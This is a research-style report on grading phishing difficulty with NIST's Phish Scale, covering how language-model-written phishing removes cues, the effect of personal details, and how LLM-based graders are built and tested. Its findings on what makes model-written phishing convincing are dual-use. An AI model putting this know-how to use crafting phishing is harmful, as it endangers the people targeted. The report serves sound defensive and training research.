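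Clicks and credential leaks peaked about six months into the programme. By twelve months, clicks had fallen by 27%, leaks by 41% and reports by 19%. The number of reports per click rose from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at twelve months, which Pistachio interprets as a shift towards vigilance. But in the second half of the year, the ratio rose only because clicks fell faster than reports.

The number of simulations per person also fell by 20%, from 3.5 to 2.8. If the company counted clicks, leaks and reports per user, having fewer simulations could explain the whole decline in reports and most of the decline in clicks. Leaks would still have fallen by about a quarter per simulation. That doesn't prove that anyone improved because, as Pogorelec notes, the stages compare overlapping groups rather than following the same employees.

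Pistachio's figures for departments are more relevant to difficulty grades. *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who clicked at least one simulation during the year ranged from 26.35% in design to 41.31% in construction, although all departments received a similar mix of difficulty levels. This fits NIST's view that a grade has to refer to an audience. The figures look high because they are cumulative. Someone with a 3% chance of clicking each of twelve emails has a 31% chance of clicking at least one.

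There are reasons beyond this data to measure more than clicks. Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly* explains that the security company uses reporting as its main measure because no organisation can keep its click rate near zero for long. Steves and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, and asked whether the first report of an email usually comes before the first click. In the study by Rozema and Davis, the report came first for nine of the 17 templates that were both reported and clicked. In those cases it typically came about half an hour before the click, so a security team would have to act quickly to benefit.

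Clicks are a better test of a difficulty grade than leaked credentials, which are closer to actual harm for an organisation but also depend on the page behind the link. About three quarters of the NIST staff who clicked the security token email stopped at the false login page, which the Phish Scale does not grade. Click counts also contain errors, because security software sometimes opens links automatically, and Rozema and Davis acknowledge that they could not remove all such false clicks.

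A report is better evidence that someone recognised a phishing email, but most people neither click nor report. In the Walmart test by Jacobs and colleagues, at least three quarters of the employees did neither.

If a grade measures how hard an email is to recognise, harder emails should get fewer reports as well as more clicks. Rozema and Davis had the data to check this, but they give reporting rates only for the training groups, not for easy, medium and hard emails.

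## Does counting cues still work when a language model writes the message?

Spelling and grammar mistakes were the most common cue in the 59 real phishing emails that Neil and colleagues graded, and a language model makes very few of them. But the Phish Scale also counts many cues that depend little on how well the author writes. Whether the count is still useful depends on how many of those cues remain in messages written by a model and whether they help readers recognize phishing.

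### What fluent writing removes

This table sorts the 23 cues by how fluent writing affects them, and shows how often each group occurred in the 59 emails.

| Effect of fluent writing | Cues | Total | Per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can remove them | Spelling and grammar mistakes; inconsistencies; generic greeting; missing signer details | 334 | 5.7 |
| Leaves them in place | Attachments; sender's name that does not fit the address; hidden links; lookalike domains; all four cues for branding, design and security symbols | 185 | 3.1 |
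| They come with the pretext | Requests for sensitive information; urgency; threats; all six common tactics, such as posing as an authority or imitating a work process | 210 | 3.6 |
| Depends on the author | Legal text; irrelevant detail | 25 | 0.4 |

The first group makes up 44% of the cues. Without it, the average would fall from 12.8 cues per email to 7.1, moving from the Some category to Few. Correcting only the spelling and grammar would leave an average of 9.3, which is still Some, so the greeting and signature matter too.

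Fluency alone doesn't fix those two. A model can greet people by name only if the attacker knows their names. In the *Engineered Persuasion* experiment, GPT-4o wrote generic greetings when it was given only the recipient's workplace. A model can invent a signature, but it may not be a good one. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five language models write 17,916 phishing emails based on people's Instagram posts. Llama 3.3 gave some senders nicknames such as "ComedyLover" and no organisation.

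The cues in the second group depend mostly on things outside the text that better wording can't change, such as where a link really leads. The cues in the third group are part of the deception. For example, a fake invoice has to look like an invoice, and that resemblance counts as imitating a business process.

A model can also add cues. According to Chen and colleagues, model-written phishing often combines more principles of persuasion than human-written phishing, which relies mainly on authority and scarcity. An extra appeal for help or special offer adds to the count. Personal details can also raise it, because Dawkins and Jacobs let raters count any content not central to an email's purpose as distracting detail. A friendly remark about the recipient's current project could therefore cause the email to be rated easier to detect.

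### The parcel notice without its mistakes

The invented parcel notice had ten cues. Suppose an attacker has a model correct the spelling, add each recipient's name and complete the signature, but change nothing else. This removes four cues: the two spelling errors, the generic greeting and the missing signer details. Six remain: the hidden link, the lookalike domain, the missing branding, the urgency, the limited-time offer and the imitated business process. The email moves from the Some category to Few.

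| Audience | Premise alignment | Grade with 10 cues | Grade with 6 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods-receiving team | Strong (20) | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Software developers | Weak (8) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Both groups together | Medium (12) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |

The developers' grade rises to moderately difficult, which seems reasonable because some of them would have noticed the spelling errors. The goods-receiving team's grade was already the highest possible, so it can't rise to show that the email has become harder for them too. The grade for both groups together changes most, rising to very difficult even though the story fits their work no better than before.

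### No grade above "very difficult"

On the Phish Scale, an email with few cues is graded moderately difficult if its alignment rating is 10 or less, and very difficult if it has any of the eleven possible ratings from 12 to 32. It can't be graded "least difficult", even if its story is completely irrelevant to the audience.

If most model-written emails have few cues, their grades will cluster at the top of the scale, and only premise alignment will separate them. Suppose a company tests its staff with three well-written emails whose alignment ratings are 12, 20 and 30. All three are graded very difficult, so the grade can't be used to explain why one gets five times as many clicks as another.

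The top grade was already broad before language models, and relying on alignment means using the part of the scale that more of the training managers found hard to apply.

### How much the details matter when every message is fluent

*Engineered Persuasion*, a study from Brigham Young University published in September 2026, tested how workplace details affect messages all written by the same model. The researchers recruited 180 working adults in the United States through an online platform. Each participant gave their name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a short description of a project the two shared.

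GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. GPT-4o failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

| Level | Details available to GPT-4o | Mean convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
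| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1, name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Level 2 and responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Level 3, coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Convincingness rose by an average of 2.40 points per level (95% interval 1.29 to 3.51). The odds of intending to click, meaning the probability of clicking divided by the probability of not clicking, rose by 28% per level (13% to 46%). This doesn't mean 28% more clicks. The share of participants who would open the link rose by about a third between Levels 1 and 4, or roughly 10% per level. (The 28% also describes the odds for an individual participant, which change more than the odds for the group as a whole.)

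The effect is clear but modest. In the statistical model, convincingness rises by 7.6 points from Level 1 to Level 4, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 comes closest to testing the removal of a cue, because it replaces a generic greeting with the recipient's name, though it also adds the job title. That step raised convincingness by 2.9 points (interval −0.6 to 6.4), so a generic greeting may not make much difference.

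Personal details also affected what participants would do instead of clicking. They would have reported about 25% of all Level 1 emails, compared with about 16% of all Level 4 emails, and were somewhat more likely to delete the Level 4 emails. An organisation that relies on reports would therefore get fewer warnings about the more convincing messages.

The apparent sender may matter as much as the amount of detail. In 300 of the 358 Level 4 emails, the sender was a named person who mentioned the recipient's coworker, and participants would have clicked in 47.3% of those. The other 58 came from a department or from someone who did not mention the coworker. The published percentages imply that participants would have clicked in only about 12 of these, or 21%, which is lower than the rate for Level 1. However, GPT-4o chose the senders and they were not assigned at random, so the emails may also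 have differed in other ways.

### When personal details raise suspicion

The participants explained what made their highest-rated and lowest-rated messages convincing or unconvincing. Of 329 comments on how relevant a message was to their work, 220 were positive and 109 negative. Many of the negative comments were about details that were wrong or too vague. One email asked a participant whose job did not involve lesson plans to fetch some. Another mentioned an events team that the participant's workplace did not have.

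Of 62 comments about whether email was the right channel for the message, 58 were negative. One participant would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link, and another would have expected a phone call. Participants also disliked some features of fluent writing, including flattery and stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well".

Fluent writing doesn't remove every inconsistency. A model can easily make the signature match the sender's name, but the message may still contradict something only the recipient knows. A rater who has only the text can't detect that kind of mistake. The Phish Scale covers part of the problem under premise alignment, but raters score how well the message fits a whole audience, so the score may not reflect a mistake about one person's job.

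The study can't show how often people would fall for these messages at work, because participants only said what they would do and knew that all the messages were simulated. They said they would open the link in 36.9% of the messages, which reflects how convincing the messages were but doesn't predict a click rate. The study included no genuine emails for comparison. Participants also supplied their own details, whereas an attacker searching online will get some wrong, as happened in the Braunschweig field experiment.

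The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), which covers the university's phishing research, reports that AI-generated messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. This 28% is unrelated to the 28% increase in odds per level. Both of the newspaper's figures appear to come from a different experiment, which compared messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by students.

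### Whether the remaining cues help readers

Winokur and colleagues provide the best evidence for continuing to count cues. Their emails, drafted with ChatGPT 5.2, contained few grammatical errors, yet extra warning signs still made phishing easier to recognise. The six signs also occurred in genuine email:

| Sign | Phishing (69 emails) | Genuine (77 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender outside the company | 74% | 18% |
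| Link | 67% | 52% |
| Urgent language | 62% | 10% |
| Generic greeting | 61% | 45% |
| Request for personal information | 32% | 6% |
| Attachment | 28% | 25% |

In this collection, links and attachments were almost as common in genuine email as in phishing, so their presence alone is weak evidence of phishing. Outside senders and urgent language distinguished the two much better. However, Winokur and colleagues deliberately varied the cues, using an earlier set of 40 emails as a guide to how often each should occur. The table therefore doesn't show which cues a model would produce on its own. An attacker who knows the recipients' names would probably use generic greetings less often than the table's 61%.

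Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that people were much less suspicious of model-written phishing than of real phishing. In their study of 70 people, one group rated model-written phishing and the other rated real phishing from a database of reported attacks. Both groups also rated some genuine emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average suspicion was 2.75 for the model-written phishing and 4.44 for the reported attacks. The group that saw the model-written phishing rated it slightly less suspicious than the genuine emails, which averaged 3.11.

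But the researchers showed participants only screenshots with the links removed, which took away some of the cues that fluent writing leaves in place. The genuine emails were old messages from the energy company Enron, which may have looked odd out of context. The phishing emails were addressed to other people, so participants could not tell whether the personal details were true. The result shows that the wording of model-written phishing gives readers little reason for suspicion, but not whether they would have noticed a false link.

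### A scale without error counts

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also used a different way of describing phishing emails, with eight yes-or-no properties taken from earlier research. They compared the 17,916 model-written emails with 3,937 real spear-phishing emails. Three language models voted on each property, and two people checked a sample. These are the results for the seven properties that the researchers could assess in both collections:

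| Property | Model-written (lowest to highest of five models) | Real phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 99.98–100% | 51% |
| Technical features, such as structured links | 98–99.8% | 78% |
| Specific call to action | 79–94% | 64% |
| Persuasive | 78–99.7% | 33% |
| Emotionally manipulative | 74–99% | 54% |
| Personalised | 75–92% | 9% |
| Credible sender | 57–88% | 15% |

Natural-sounding language separates the two collections well, but it is useless for comparing model-written emails with each other, since practically all of them have it. Personalisation and the sender's credibility still vary, so an assessor who wants to rank these emails should use those two features instead of the quality of the writing.

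The comparison exaggerates how much better language models are than criminals at phishing. The models used people's Instagram posts, while the real emails came from a database of phishing that somebody had already recognised. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the models' advantage mainly to this personal information rather than to fluency.

Their eight properties cannot yet replace the Phish Scale. The yes-or-no answers create new ceilings. For example, GPT-4's emails counted as persuasive 99.7% of the time, so that property barely distinguishes one from another. There is also no rule for combining the properties into a difficulty grade, and the researchers did not test them against clicks. Chen and colleagues warn that convincing text is not evidence that phishing works, because few studies measure whether people click, disclose information or pay.

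The eighth property, contextual relevance, is the closest to premise alignment and also requires information about the recipient. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues left it out for the real phishing messages because they lacked that information.

### Keeping the count or changing it

The main argument for still counting cues is that most phishing emails contain some even after a model has corrected the text. Of the 59 emails that Neil and colleagues studied, 56 had at least one technical cue, such as a hidden link or a lookalike domain. Many criminals also use AI carelessly, so counting mistakes can still distinguish their emails from better ones.

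A fixed list also makes grades comparable over time. If an organisation's incoming phishing averaged 13 cues in 2023 and seven in 2026, the change would be evidence that readers now have fewer chances to notice something wrong. If the organisation had replaced its list in between, it could not tell whether the emails or the scoring had changed. A rise in difficulty grades may be accurate rather than a fault in the scale, since phishing without obvious mistakes may be harder to recognise.

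The count also includes features that make an email more convincing. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised messages based on scarcity more easily, while adding authority made phishing harder to detect. In clumsy phishing, many errors may outweigh such features. But in a well-written email with six cues, three may come from the pretext, as in the parcel notice, and the total is then a poor guide to how suspicious a reader will be.

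Raising or lowering the thresholds would not solve this. NIST could split the Few category to separate emails with three cues from those with seven, but it would need click rates for many well-written emails to place the boundary. It would also have to show that the difference between three and seven still matters to readers. The Walmart test by Jacobs and colleagues may help, although its preliminary results compare only types of cue.

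New cues would be more useful if they described mistakes that language models still make. Winokur and colleagues included some of these mistakes in their emails, such as an IT department asking for payroll information, but did not record them separately. *Engineered Persuasion* suggests two more: an unusual channel for the request and details that don't fit the recipient's job. Raters would need to know the organisation to spot most of these, and they would have to avoid counting the same mismatch again under premise alignment.

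A more cautious change would keep all 23 cues but report a subtotal for each group. The original parcel notice would have four cues that fluent writing can remove, three that it leaves in place and three from the pretext. The rewritten version would have zero, three and three. The totals would still be ten and six, so old grades would remain comparable, and an assessor could see that only the writing had improved. Printing the alignment rating beside the grade would also help distinguish between emails graded "very difficult". Neither change requires new data, but testing whether the extra numbers predict behaviour would require click rates.

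Personalised campaigns are impractical to grade by hand, whatever list of cues is used. The Phish Scale grades one email for an audience, but a model can write a different email for every recipient. The models at Braunschweig wrote 3,310 emails, which would take one person about 276 hours to grade at five minutes each.

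## Can a language model grade difficulty as an expert would?

Software could grade thousands of personalised emails, which nobody has time to do by hand. An automated grader uses a language model and ordinary code to assign each email a difficulty grade. There is good evidence that models can answer simple yes-or-no questions about phishing emails much as trained people do. There is much less evidence about complete grades, and part of every grade depends on facts about the recipients that the email doesn't contain.

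### How an automated grader works

The grader needs the email file, a screenshot of the email and a description of its audience. The file includes the text, the real address behind each link and the headers, which give the sender's name and address. The audience description should cover what the recipients do, how requests normally reach them, what is happening at work and what training they have had.

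A grader that follows the Phish Scale could then work like this:

1. Code extracts facts that need no judgement, such as the address behind each link and the type of each attachment.
2. The model answers a question about each cue and quotes every passage that it counts as an instance.
3. Code checks that each quotation really occurs in the email, drops any passage the model listed twice and adds up the rest.
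4. The model scores each of the five elements of premise alignment and cites the line of the audience description that supports the score.
5. Code calculates the alignment rating and looks up the grade in NIST's table.

Because code does the arithmetic, the same answers always produce the same grade. If a grade looks wrong, a reviewer can find the answer that caused it and correct that answer without starting again.

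The model can't quote a passage as evidence when a cue is something missing from the email. Two of the ten cues in the invented parcel notice, the missing branding and the missing signer details, are of this kind. For these, the model can only report which parts of the email it checked, and a reviewer has to check the whole email rather than one passage.

The designer also has to settle the scoring rules that the user guide by Dawkins and Jacobs leaves unclear, such as whether an attached image counts as a cue. A human rater can decide these questions case by case, but an automated grader needs a fixed rule. Designers may choose different rules, so two graders built on the same model could give the same email different grades.

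### What a quotation proves

A model asked for evidence doesn't always provide it. In *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025), four fairly small models classified emails, named the phishing technique and justified their answers. Two, Phi-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had formatting problems that left the justification empty for up to a third of the emails. An automated grader should treat a missing quotation as an unanswered question, because counting it as "no cue" would make the email seem harder to detect than it is.

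A model may also give a reason that had little to do with its answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, 2025) tested for this by comparing the words that most influenced a model's verdict with those that most influenced its explanation. The two sets of words matched more closely for Llama models than for a model called Wizard, but the Llama models did not classify emails reliably, and Wizard was more accurate.

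This mismatch does little harm when the model is counting cues. If the model quotes a misspelled word, the misspelling is there, whatever led the model to report it. The mismatch matters more for premise alignment. A model might score a story 8 for workplace relevance because the story sounds businesslike, then cite a loosely related line about the audience. The line would be genuine, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether it justifies an 8.

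### Asking for a single score

A much simpler method is to show the model an email and ask for one number. In their spear-phishing experiment, Heiding and colleagues used scores from 0 to 100 for suspicion, importance, relevance and quality. The quality and relevance scores were meant to help the system choose between templates with less human involvement.

A suspicion score of 70 doesn't show whether the model based it on a false domain or only on the email's tone. The score also doesn't measure how suspicious a reader would be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged every model-written email in that experiment, although more than half of the people who were sent them clicked. It would be better to ask the model how hard the email would be for people to detect, but the answer would still depend on which people the model assumed.

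A model that gives an email a single overall score might predict clicks better than one that applies the Phish Scale faithfully. The scale counts every threat as a sign of phishing, even when the threat makes people more likely to click, and a model that judges the email as a whole could allow for this. Its scores would have to be tested against clicks rather than against the ratings of experts who use the scale.

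Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always make it more accurate. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared single and split judgements on a related task, in which three small safety models had to recognise requests for help with spear phishing. In one version, each model received a policy describing four warning signs and gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged each sign separately and gave supporting evidence before its verdict.

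| Safety model | Detected with a single verdict | Detected with separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| LlamaGuard | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.3% | 69.0% |

Separate judgements helped one model slightly and made the other two considerably worse. All 1,750 requests in this test were malicious, so the test can't show whether separate judgements reduced false alarms. Much larger models may handle a long list of questions better. The main reason to prefer separate judgements is that people can check them. A designer should still test whether they are more accurate.

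### What the email does not reveal

The parts of the Phish Scale draw on different information:

| Part of the scale | Where most of the information is |
|---|---|
| 15 cues: errors, language and content, common tactics | The text |
| 4 technical cues | Headers, link addresses and attachments |
| 4 visual cues | The email as it appears on screen |
| 5 elements of premise alignment | Knowledge of the audience |

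The divisions are not exact. A model can recognise a lookalike domain only if it knows the real one, and an outdated logo only if it knows the current one. It probably knows the domain and logo of a large courier, but not those of a company's internal holiday-booking system. It may need the staff directory to notice that a sender is posing as a colleague.

Leaving out an input can change the grade. In the parcel notice, seven of the ten cues are in the text. Detecting the hidden link and the lookalike domain requires the link addresses and headers, and detecting the missing branding requires the image. A grader given only the text would count seven cues and put the email in the Few category instead of Some. For a combined audience of the goods-receiving team and the software developers, this would raise the grade from moderately difficult to very difficult.

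Missing information about the audience is a bigger problem. The same parcel notice had an alignment rating of 20 for the goods-receiving team and 8 for the developers. A model given only the email has to rate it the same for both groups, so at least one rating must be wrong. The email is enough to guess that parcels matter to people who handle them, but not to tell whether couriers normally contact the company by email.

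Such details matter to readers, as the complaints in *Engineered Persuasion* about unsuitable channels showed. If the audience description doesn't mention that staff share documents in Microsoft Teams, the grader won't flag a document sent by email as odd.

A model can work out some of the other elements of premise alignment for itself. It can use the email's date and general knowledge to recognise that a delivery notice fits the weeks before the holidays, and it can recognise that a threatened loss of pay would worry people. But only the organisation knows what training people have had, and a grader that assumes they have had none will rate alignment up to eight points too high.

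When the training score is missing, it would be better for the grader to report it as unknown and give a range. For the two groups together, the first four elements of the parcel notice add up to 14. Subtracting a training score of 0 to 8 gives a rating between 6 and 14, which is Weak or Medium. With ten cues, the grade would be either "moderately to least difficult" or "moderately difficult". The range shows readers that asking about training might change the grade, but that no answer would make it "very difficult".

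Grading mistakes can also affect how an organisation judges its staff. *PishWife* (Davis and Rozema, 2026) describes a simulation platform that gives each user a "Gullibility Index" based on opening, clicking, submitting data and reporting, adjusted for the email's difficulty on the Phish Scale. If a grader wrongly calls an email easy, the people who clicked it will presumably look more gullible than they are.

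### A reduced Phish Scale for threat analysis

Skorin, Pinacho-Davidson and Gutierrez deal most directly with automating the Phish Scale. At the International Conference on Agents and Artificial Intelligence (ICAART) in March 2026, they presented a method that uses a reduced version of the scale. It is intended for threat analysis and for red teams, people authorised to attack an organisation or probe an AI model to find its weaknesses. This purpose is stated in the paper's bibliographic record, which is not evidence of how closely the method's grades match those of experts.

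A reduced scale makes sense for threat analysis, because an analyst often has a phishing email without knowing much about its recipients. But the elements hardest to automate may also be the most important. Of the seven NIST emails that Steves and colleagues graded, the warning about restricted websites had the second-highest number of cues, which alone would suggest that it was easy to detect, but it also had the second-highest click rate.

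Dropping cues creates a different problem, because NIST's thresholds assume the rater looks for all 23. Without the technical and visual cues, the average number of cues in the 59 real phishing emails that Neil and colleagues studied falls from 12.8 to 9.6, just above the limit for Few. A reduced scale therefore needs its own thresholds, and its top grade, even if also called "very difficult", won't necessarily mean the same as NIST's.

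In the fairest test, experts would grade the emails on the full scale, using everything they know about the audience, while the software used the reduced scale. If the experts also used the reduced scale, high agreement would show that the software applies it correctly, but not that the omitted elements are unimportant.

Pinacho-Davidson and Gutierrez had earlier supervised a related project at the University of Concepción in Chile. Michel Carmona (2025), in *Sistema de detección de spear phishing basado en modelos de lenguaje*, built a system to detect spear phishing in Spanish. A language model answers a fixed set of questions about an email, and a separate classifier uses the answers to decide whether the email is phishing. Michel Carmona tried versions with eight and eleven questions.

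The system reads only the body of the email, because headers vary between providers and can look genuine when an attacker has taken over a real account. This is reasonable for a detector that has to work on many mail systems, but a difficulty grader with the same restriction would miss the mismatched names and false domains that some readers notice. The thesis does not show which inputs the later ICAART method uses.

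Michel Carmona also gives an example of why detecting phishing differs from grading it. A genuine advert from the education company EF extends a discount deadline, names a manager as its sender, makes a special offer and refers to the reader's earlier interest. Phishing uses the same techniques, and the thesis concludes that only the intention separates a good advert from a good phishing email. A detector has to find some sign of that intention, while a grader is given an email known to be phishing and only has to judge how well the techniques would work.

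### Three models compared with two people

The most detailed comparison of models with human coders comes from the study of phishing based on Instagram posts. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues checked the majority votes of their panel of three models against people's answers on two tasks.

| | Is it spear phishing? | Which of eight properties does it have? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails checked | 200 reported phishing emails | 150 model-written emails |
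| Answers per email | 1 | 8 |
| Kappa between the two people | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Kappa among the three models | – | 0.70 |
| Panel's match with the people's agreed answers | 99% | 97.75% |

The 99% therefore applies only to the label "spear phishing or not", on which the panel made two mistakes in 200 emails. For the panel's judgement of how persuasive or credible an email is, the relevant figure is 97.75%, or 1,173 correct answers out of 1,200.

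In the second check, no model judged emails it had written. The people and the models used the same written definitions and could see the Instagram posts behind each email, so they could check whether a personal detail was real. A workplace grader would need an equally good description of the emails' recipients.

But 97.75% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the answers were "yes". Across the full set of model-written emails, giving each of the five models that wrote them equal weight, the panel answered "yes" about 90% of the time. If the 150 checked emails were similar, a program that always answered "yes" would have matched the people on about 90% of the answers. Kappa allows for this:

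kappa ≈ (0.978 − 0.825) / (1 − 0.825) ≈ 0.87

That is still high, but it combines easy questions with harder ones. Almost every email counted as naturally written, so agreement on that property is weak evidence of the models' judgement. Most of the disagreements were about the sender's credibility. The panel sometimes rejected a sender who fitted the recipient's posts, or accepted a generic one with no support in the email.

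Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues don't give separate figures for each property, but we can estimate a range for agreement on the sender's credibility. The panel answered "yes" to this question for about 72% of the model-written emails, so chance agreement would be about 60%. If half of the 27 errors concerned the sender, the panel and the people agreed on about 91% of the 150 emails, and kappa was about 0.77. If all 27 did, they agreed on 82%, and kappa was about 0.55.

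The disagreement may come partly from how the question is defined. According to the codebook, the answer is "yes" if the email includes sender details, such as a name or nickname, to create credibility. Elsewhere the paper describes the question as whether the sender is realistic and plausible. A sender called "ComedyLover" could meet the first definition but not the second. An expert and a model can both read the wording carefully and still disagree, so clearer wording might improve agreement more than a better model would.

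The people checked these property ratings only on model-written emails. The panel also rated seven of the properties in 3,937 real spear-phishing emails, where it answered "yes" only about 44% of the time, so a model couldn't get most answers right just by saying "yes". The check on 200 real emails covered the spear-phishing label, so it provides no direct evidence about those ratings.

### From yes-or-no answers to a grade

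A Phish Scale grade requires 32 answers, compared with eight in this study. The guide's worksheet has 27 questions about cues, and premise alignment adds five scores. If a grader answered each item correctly 97.75% of the time, and its errors were independent, only about 48% of emails would have no errors (0.9775 to the power of 32). Many errors wouldn't change the grade, because one extra cue seldom moves an email into another category. Still, high accuracy on individual questions doesn't guarantee equally accurate grades.

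Scoring alignment is also harder than answering a yes-or-no question. Two raters may agree that a story is relevant to someone's work but disagree on whether it deserves a 4 or an 8. The Instagram study defines an email as personalised if it contains multiple personal details, so a panel that judges this correctly may still be poor at judging how well the details fit the recipient's job.

The same study also examined whether these properties predict how people react. Participants rated 35 model-written emails for the eight properties and for suspicion. They were less suspicious of emails that they considered more personalised (a correlation of −0.49) or whose sender they found more credible (−0.44). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

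These correlations support paying attention to personalisation and the sender. But the ratings and the suspicion came from the same participants, so someone who distrusted an email may have rated it lower on every property. A direct test of the panel would compare its ratings with the suspicion of people who had not been asked about the properties. The sample is also only 35 emails, so a correlation of −0.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7.

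### Models that look for persuasion

Researchers were measuring persuasion in phishing before large language models became common. In *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, Van der Heijden and Allodi (2019) argue that principles such as authority and scarcity may not separate fraudulent messages from legitimite ones, because advertisers and employers use them too. But they consider the principles a solid basis for estimating how persuasive a message will be, which is closer to the purpose of a difficulty grade.

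The Instagram study offers some support for the first part of that argument. Its panel also rated 2,000 genuine Enron emails and found that 55% were persuasive and 56% had a specific call to action. Only about 7% used emotional manipulation, compared with roughly 92% of the model-written phishing emails. Some persuasive features are therefore much better signs of phishing than others, at least in emails like these.

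Language models make this kind of annotation easier because they can work from a written definition instead of thousands of labelled training examples. *PEEK* (2024) used a model-based tool to look for five of these principles in unusual model-written phishing emails, giving it only a description of each one. A Phish Scale grader would use NIST's descriptions of the cues in the same way. Experts still have to label some emails to check whether the model applies the definitions as they would.

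Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, combined a model's answers into a "phishing-level score". They asked it yes-or-no and scaled questions about urgency, flattery, pressure to click, suspicious links and several other features. They then used the score to choose and adjust synthetic emails for training a small, fast detector.

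The researchers also compared the answers with the emails' known labels. Questions about urgency and suspicious links separated phishing from genuine email well, while some others were less useful. This comparison is a sensible way to choose questions for a detector. Choosing questions for a difficulty grader would require comparing the answers with clicks or expert grades on phishing emails alone, and a question that separates phishing from genuine email could be useless for that purpose.

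A high phishing-level score could mean that an email is easy for people to recognise, because its signs are obvious. But reversing the score wouldn't make it measure difficulty. One question is whether the email uses the recipient's name or includes overly specific details. This treats personal details as a possible sign of phishing, but in *Engineered Persuasion* messages with more of them were more convincing.

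*Profiler* (2022) contrasts its own risk score with the Phish Scale. The Phish Scale sorts known phishing emails by how hard they are to detect, while Profiler combines three models to give any email a numerical risk score. That score helps in deciding whether to block a message, but it may be a poor guide to how many people would fall for a known phishing email.

Eskandarian and colleagues also describe a detector by Nahmias and colleagues, in which several language models answer questions about persuasion in an email and a simpler program uses their answers to classify it. Nahmias and colleagues trained the detector on older phishing and genuine emails, then tested it on 333 spear-phishing emails written by a language model. It achieved an F1 score of 91%, a measure that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flagged emails that were phishing. The models' answers were therefore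 useful for detecting a new type of phishing.

This result makes it plausible that similar answers could help predict difficulty. But Nahmias and colleagues trained their program on emails labeled as phishing or not phishing. To train one that grades difficulty, researchers would need a large collection of phishing emails with expert grades or click rates, including many that differ in difficulty for the same audience.

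## How is an automated grader's reliability tested, and how does it fail?

An organisation can test an automated grader in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | What the tester compares | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same email | The grader's answers from identical runs | Whether the answers are right |
| Reword the instructions | Its answers to two versions of the same question | Whether the answers are right |
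| Check the cues | Its cues and the experts' cues | Whether the final grade is right |
| Check the grades | Its grades and the experts' grades | Whether either predicts behaviour |
| Check the clicks | Its grades and the recipients' click rates | Whether the result holds for other audiences |

Most evidence on these tests comes from research on language models as judges, where a model rates a text, often one written by another model. Little of this research covers phishing, so it is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes a grader will make than to how often it will make them.

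### Repeating the same email

The tester submits each email several times with the same instructions and audience description. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three runs at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. They also switch off caching so that the service can't return a stored answer. Earlier studies they cite found that models repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

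Ordinary chatbots can be much less consistent. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same 2,000 emails and prompts in six runs. ChatGPT accepted every email, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Copilot was reliable on the emails it processed, but it processed fewer. Some of Gemini's answers were incomplete or malformed. Testers should therefore count missing answers as well as changed ones, because a grader could otherwise look reliable by skipping the difficult emails.

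A grader can also give the same wrong answer every time. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, had five models identify what 99 emails asked the reader to do, such as follow a link or open an attachment. Each model labelled every email five times, and the researchers compared the labels with those of two experts.

| Model | Consistency | Right in all five runs |
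|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 99% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | 62% |

DeepSeek Chat's consistency score is consistent with 492 of its 495 answers having matched its usual answer for the email. If so, its answers varied on at most three emails. But it got 14 emails wrong in at least one of the five runs, so it gave the same wrong answer all five times on at least 11 of them.

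The results of a repeat test also go out of date. Norman and colleagues ran all their evaluations within five weeks and warn that companies sometimes change hosted models without notice. A tester should keep a fixed set of emails and have the grader score them again at regular intervals.

### Rewording the instructions

If a grader's answer depends on how someone phrases the question, it is partly measuring the phrasing. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate this effect from a model's ordinary inconsistency:

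cost of rewording = agreement between identical runs − agreement between wordings

If a grader gives 96% of emails the same grade when the tester repeats the instructions, and 88% when the tester rewords them, rewording lowers agreement by eight percentage points. This subtraction is misleading for a very inconsistent grader, because its agreement is already too low to fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for models that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

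One study tested 25 models on 880 items. The models judged whether statements were true, which of two passages was more relevant, which of two answers was better, and how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the drop for coherence ratings was about three times the next largest. Premise alignment also uses a rating scale, with each of its five elements given one of five scores from 0 to 8, so its scores will probably be less stable than yes-or-no answers about cues.

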